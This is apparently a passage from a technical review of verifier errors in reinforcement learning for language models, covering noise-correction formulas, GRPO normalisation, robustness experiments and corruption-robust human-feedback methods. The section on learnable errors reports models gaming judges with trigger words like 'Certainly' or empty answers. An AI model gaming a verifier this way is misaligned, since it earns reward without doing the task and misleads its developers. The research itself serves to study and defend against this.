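*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers (false negatives), for example when the model writes 0.5 instead of 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Unit tests for code tend to miss bugs and so accept incorrect programs (false positives). Language models acting as judges also tend to accept wrong answers. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase made one such judge, Llama-3-70B, accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average.

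### Correcting verdicts with known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁, whatever the answer looks like. If R is the clean reward (1 or 0), the average verdict is then ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R. Solving for R gives a corrected reward for each verdict r:

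(r − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

If 10% of wrong answers pass (ρ₀ = 0.1) and 20% of correct answers fail (ρ₁ = 0.2), the correction turns a verdict of 1 into 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a verdict of 0 into −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1)/0.7 = 1. A wrong answer's average is 0.

The correction multiplies the variance of the verdicts by 1/0.7², or about two. It also widens the average difference between verdicts on correct and wrong answers from 0.7 to 1. The standard deviation grows by the same factor as this difference, so the learner gains no information. If half the answers are correct, the learner needs about twice as many answers as it would with perfect verdicts, or 25 times as many if both error rates are 0.4.

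### Why normalisation cancels the correction

Cai and colleagues apply their corrections to GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

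Suppose the verifier accepts two of eight answers, scoring those two 1 and the other six 0. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. Replacing the scores 1 and 0 with 1.29 and −0.14 doesn't change these advantages, because subtracting the average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the rescaling.

An earlier version of the paper computed group-normalised advantages from the corrected rewards. This normalisation cancels the correction, so training would be identical to training without it. The current version acknowledges this and divides by a fixed or slowly changing scale instead.

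Even then, if the learner subtracts the average reward, the correction only makes each update 1/0.7 times as large, like a higher learning rate. AdamW, the optimiser that Cai and colleagues use, largely cancels constant changes in update size, although the rescaling can still affect the balance between the reward and a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

If the errors occur at constant rates and ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, they shrink the average update without changing its direction. The learner needs more data whether or not it knows the rates, and not knowing them does little additional harm.

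### A correction that needs one rate

The second correction weights the update for each answer by ρ₁ if the verifier accepted it and by ρ₁ − 1 if the verifier rejected it, without using a group average. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one, so the model learns by making wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards. The user doesn't have to supply ρ₀.

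These weights are the verdicts minus 0.8. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, so a wrong value of ρ₁ doesn't change its direction and affects only the noise. This agrees with a test in which the true ρ₁ was 0.2 and the results hardly changed when the supplied value ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. The first correction did worse when the error rates were overestimated.

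The earlier version of the paper multiplied these weights by the normalised advantages. A rejected answer has a negative weight and a negative advantage, so the product would be positive and training would make rejected answers more likely. The current version uses the weights alone. Both versions report the same average scores for one of the models, so the code may never have used the earlier formula.

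To estimate ρ₁ during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model called TinyV to recheck a random 10% of the answers rejected by the rule-based checker. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV rechecks about 60 and overturns 15. That suggests 150 false negatives in all, so the estimate of ρ₁ is 150/(150 + 400), or 27%. The method then averages this with earlier estimates.

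These appeals resemble the verification of bandit rewards, but TinyV can also be wrong. If 5 of the 15 answers whose rejection it overturned were wrong, the true rate would be 20%. The estimate also assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

### Scores with injected and real errors

Cai and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They first added random errors with ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2. Uncorrected training did clearly worse than training on clean verdicts, and both corrections recovered most of the difference. The errors also damaged other abilities. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after uncorrected training, but was 73.8 with the first correction and 74.2 with the second.

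Constant error rates of this size should slow learning but not erase 30 points of unrelated ability, and rescaling alone should not restore those points. The benefit may therefore come partly from replacing GRPO's usual normalisation.

The second experiment used the errors that a rule-based checker makes on its own. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across six sets of mathematics problems.

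| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3 | 25.7 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 32.1 | 29.6 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 40.1 | 39.3 |
| Checker with appeals and second correction | 33.7 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

The second correction gained 2 to 3 points over the plain checker and required about 8,000 calls to TinyV for the smallest model. With eight attempts per problem, the gain was 1.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.9 for the DeepSeek model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse than with the plain checker.

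### How much random error training tolerates

Experimental results differ on how much error is harmful. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write code and reversed the verdicts for randomly chosen groups of answers. The model's validation score stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They caution that their confidence intervals allow larger losses.

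Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% after clean training. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. In another study in the survey, random reward errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rate. That study had left out a standard limit on the size of updates, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

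The pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. Gupta and Joshi note that in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing whole groups at higher rates. Group normalisation may explain this. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing every verdict still gives them equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group. Reversing only one verdict gives that wrong answer an advantage of 2.65, so training makes the model more likely to produce it.

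*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the effects of false positives and false negatives. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of a perfect checker's verdicts, with five runs per setting. The model learned when the false-positive and false-negative rates added up to less than 1, stopped learning when they added up to exactly 1, and got worse above that. With a sum of 0.7, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% after clean training.

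A simple count suggests why false positives do more harm to a weak model. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 answers are correct. A verifier that wrongly rejects 70% of correct answers accepts 30 answers, all correct. A verifier that wrongly accepts 70% of wrong answers accepts 730, of which 100 are correct. For a model that gets 90% right, the same count suggests that false positives do less harm than false negatives.

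*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the claims of robustness, arguing that earlier experiments looked robust mainly because many of their supposedly wrong reference answers were right. Gupta and Joshi cite one set of supposedly wrong answers of which 16.4% were right. When the wrong reference answers were the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell steadily as their share rose, and training only on them lowered it by 9 points on the same mathematics test. Two newer techniques for stabilising training did no better than ordinary GRPO.

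These results are compatible if the kind of error matters. A randomly reversed reward favours no particular wrong answer, so over many answers the effects of such reversals tend to cancel. But if a wrong reference answer matches a mistake the model makes, the model is rewarded every time it repeats that mistake.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Suppose 10% of a model's wrong answers begin with "Certainly", and a judge accepts all of these but no other wrong answers. Its false-positive rate, ρ₀, is 10%, the same as if it accepted a random 10% of wrong answers. With a random judge, the model can raise its reward only by being correct more often, but with this one it can earn full reward on every question by starting with "Certainly". As the model learns to do so, ρ₀ rises from 10% to 100%, while a correction that assumes 10% still turns each false acceptance into a reward of 1.29.

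Cai and colleagues show that the average update then contains an extra term, the covariance between the correction's weights and the model's gradient among equally correct answers. This term can make the update point in the wrong direction. They recommend combining their corrections with verifiers that are harder to fool.

Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested such triggers on arithmetic problems. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the model solved 0.6% of problems after training, compared with 85.6% after clean training. With "Certainly" as the trigger, it solved 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, since it could get more reward by solving the problems.

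The same happens with errors that nobody planted. In one study in the survey, a judge tended to accept answers with a stock opening, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. These judges are like the faulty sensor in the shower. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner that cannot rule out such errors has no guarantee.

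Some systematic errors do little damage. In a study of incomplete unit tests, false positives raised the training reward by more than 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points.

Even without deliberate exploitation, error rates change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so ρ₀ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Its false-negative rate also varied with difficulty, from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems to 49% on the hardest. A single estimate of ρ₀ or ρ₁ can therefore be badly wrong where the model has most to learn.

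### Corrupted human comparisons

In the usual model of human comparisons, a person prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is A's clean reward minus B's. If Δ = 1, the probability is 73%. The other 27% of clean judgements favour the worse response, so a surprising label is weak evidence of tampering.

Labels for a single pair cannot determine both the reward difference, Δ, and the error rate. If 65% of labels favor A, Δ may be 0.62 with no false labels, or 0.79 with 10% of labels reversed at random. Comparing many pairs helps only if the developer assumes something about how their rewards are related, such as that reward is a linear function of known features.

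Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use a linear reward with d features. In each of K episodes, the learner acts, and a person compares the result once with a fixed reference. An adversary sees the person's choice and may reverse up to C labels over the whole run. The learner tries to maximise the average reward in the worst share α of outcomes, so α = 0.1 means the worst tenth. When the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret is of order

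(d/κ)·(√(K/α) + C/α),

up to logarithms. Here κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. It is small when some comparisons are so one-sided that the choices reveal little about the size of the difference.

Corruption does more harm when the objective emphasizes bad outcomes. For K = 10,000, the corruption term exceeds the other term once C passes 100 if α = 1, but once C passes about 32 if α = 0.1. The threshold is lower because a false label can affect the learner's estimate of exactly the outcomes in the worst tenth, and the objective gives each of them up to ten times its usual weight.

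Like the linear bandit method of He and colleagues, the algorithm gives less weight to observations about which the learner is still uncertain. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so the adversary cannot influence the weight. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the algorithm had lower regret than a robust version without the weights. But the user must supply an upper limit on C, as with the bandit algorithms that widen their margins.

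Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, consider a fixed dataset in which an adversary may alter a share ε of the records. Each record compares two sequences of play on behalf of n agents. They seek a set of policies from which no agent can gain much by changing its own policy alone, and they measure error as the sum of what each agent could gain this way.

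If the data cover every direction of the feature space well, the error from corruption is nearly proportional to nε. If they cover only one equilibrium and each agent's departures from it, the bound on this error is of order n√ε. For two agents and ε = 1%, these are 0.02 and 0.2, ignoring constants. The algorithms behind both results take too long to run in general because they search for an exact kind of equilibrium. For a weaker kind, in which the agents may coordinate their choices, Nika and colleagues give a much faster algorithm that keeps the √ε rate.

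These algorithms need ε in advance because it determines how many records the first step leaves out when estimating the rewards. The grid method of Jain and colleagues could in principle replace this step with one that doesn't require ε, since it works with any estimator that has a known error guarantee. But the next step considers every reward function within a distance of the estimate that also depends on ε.
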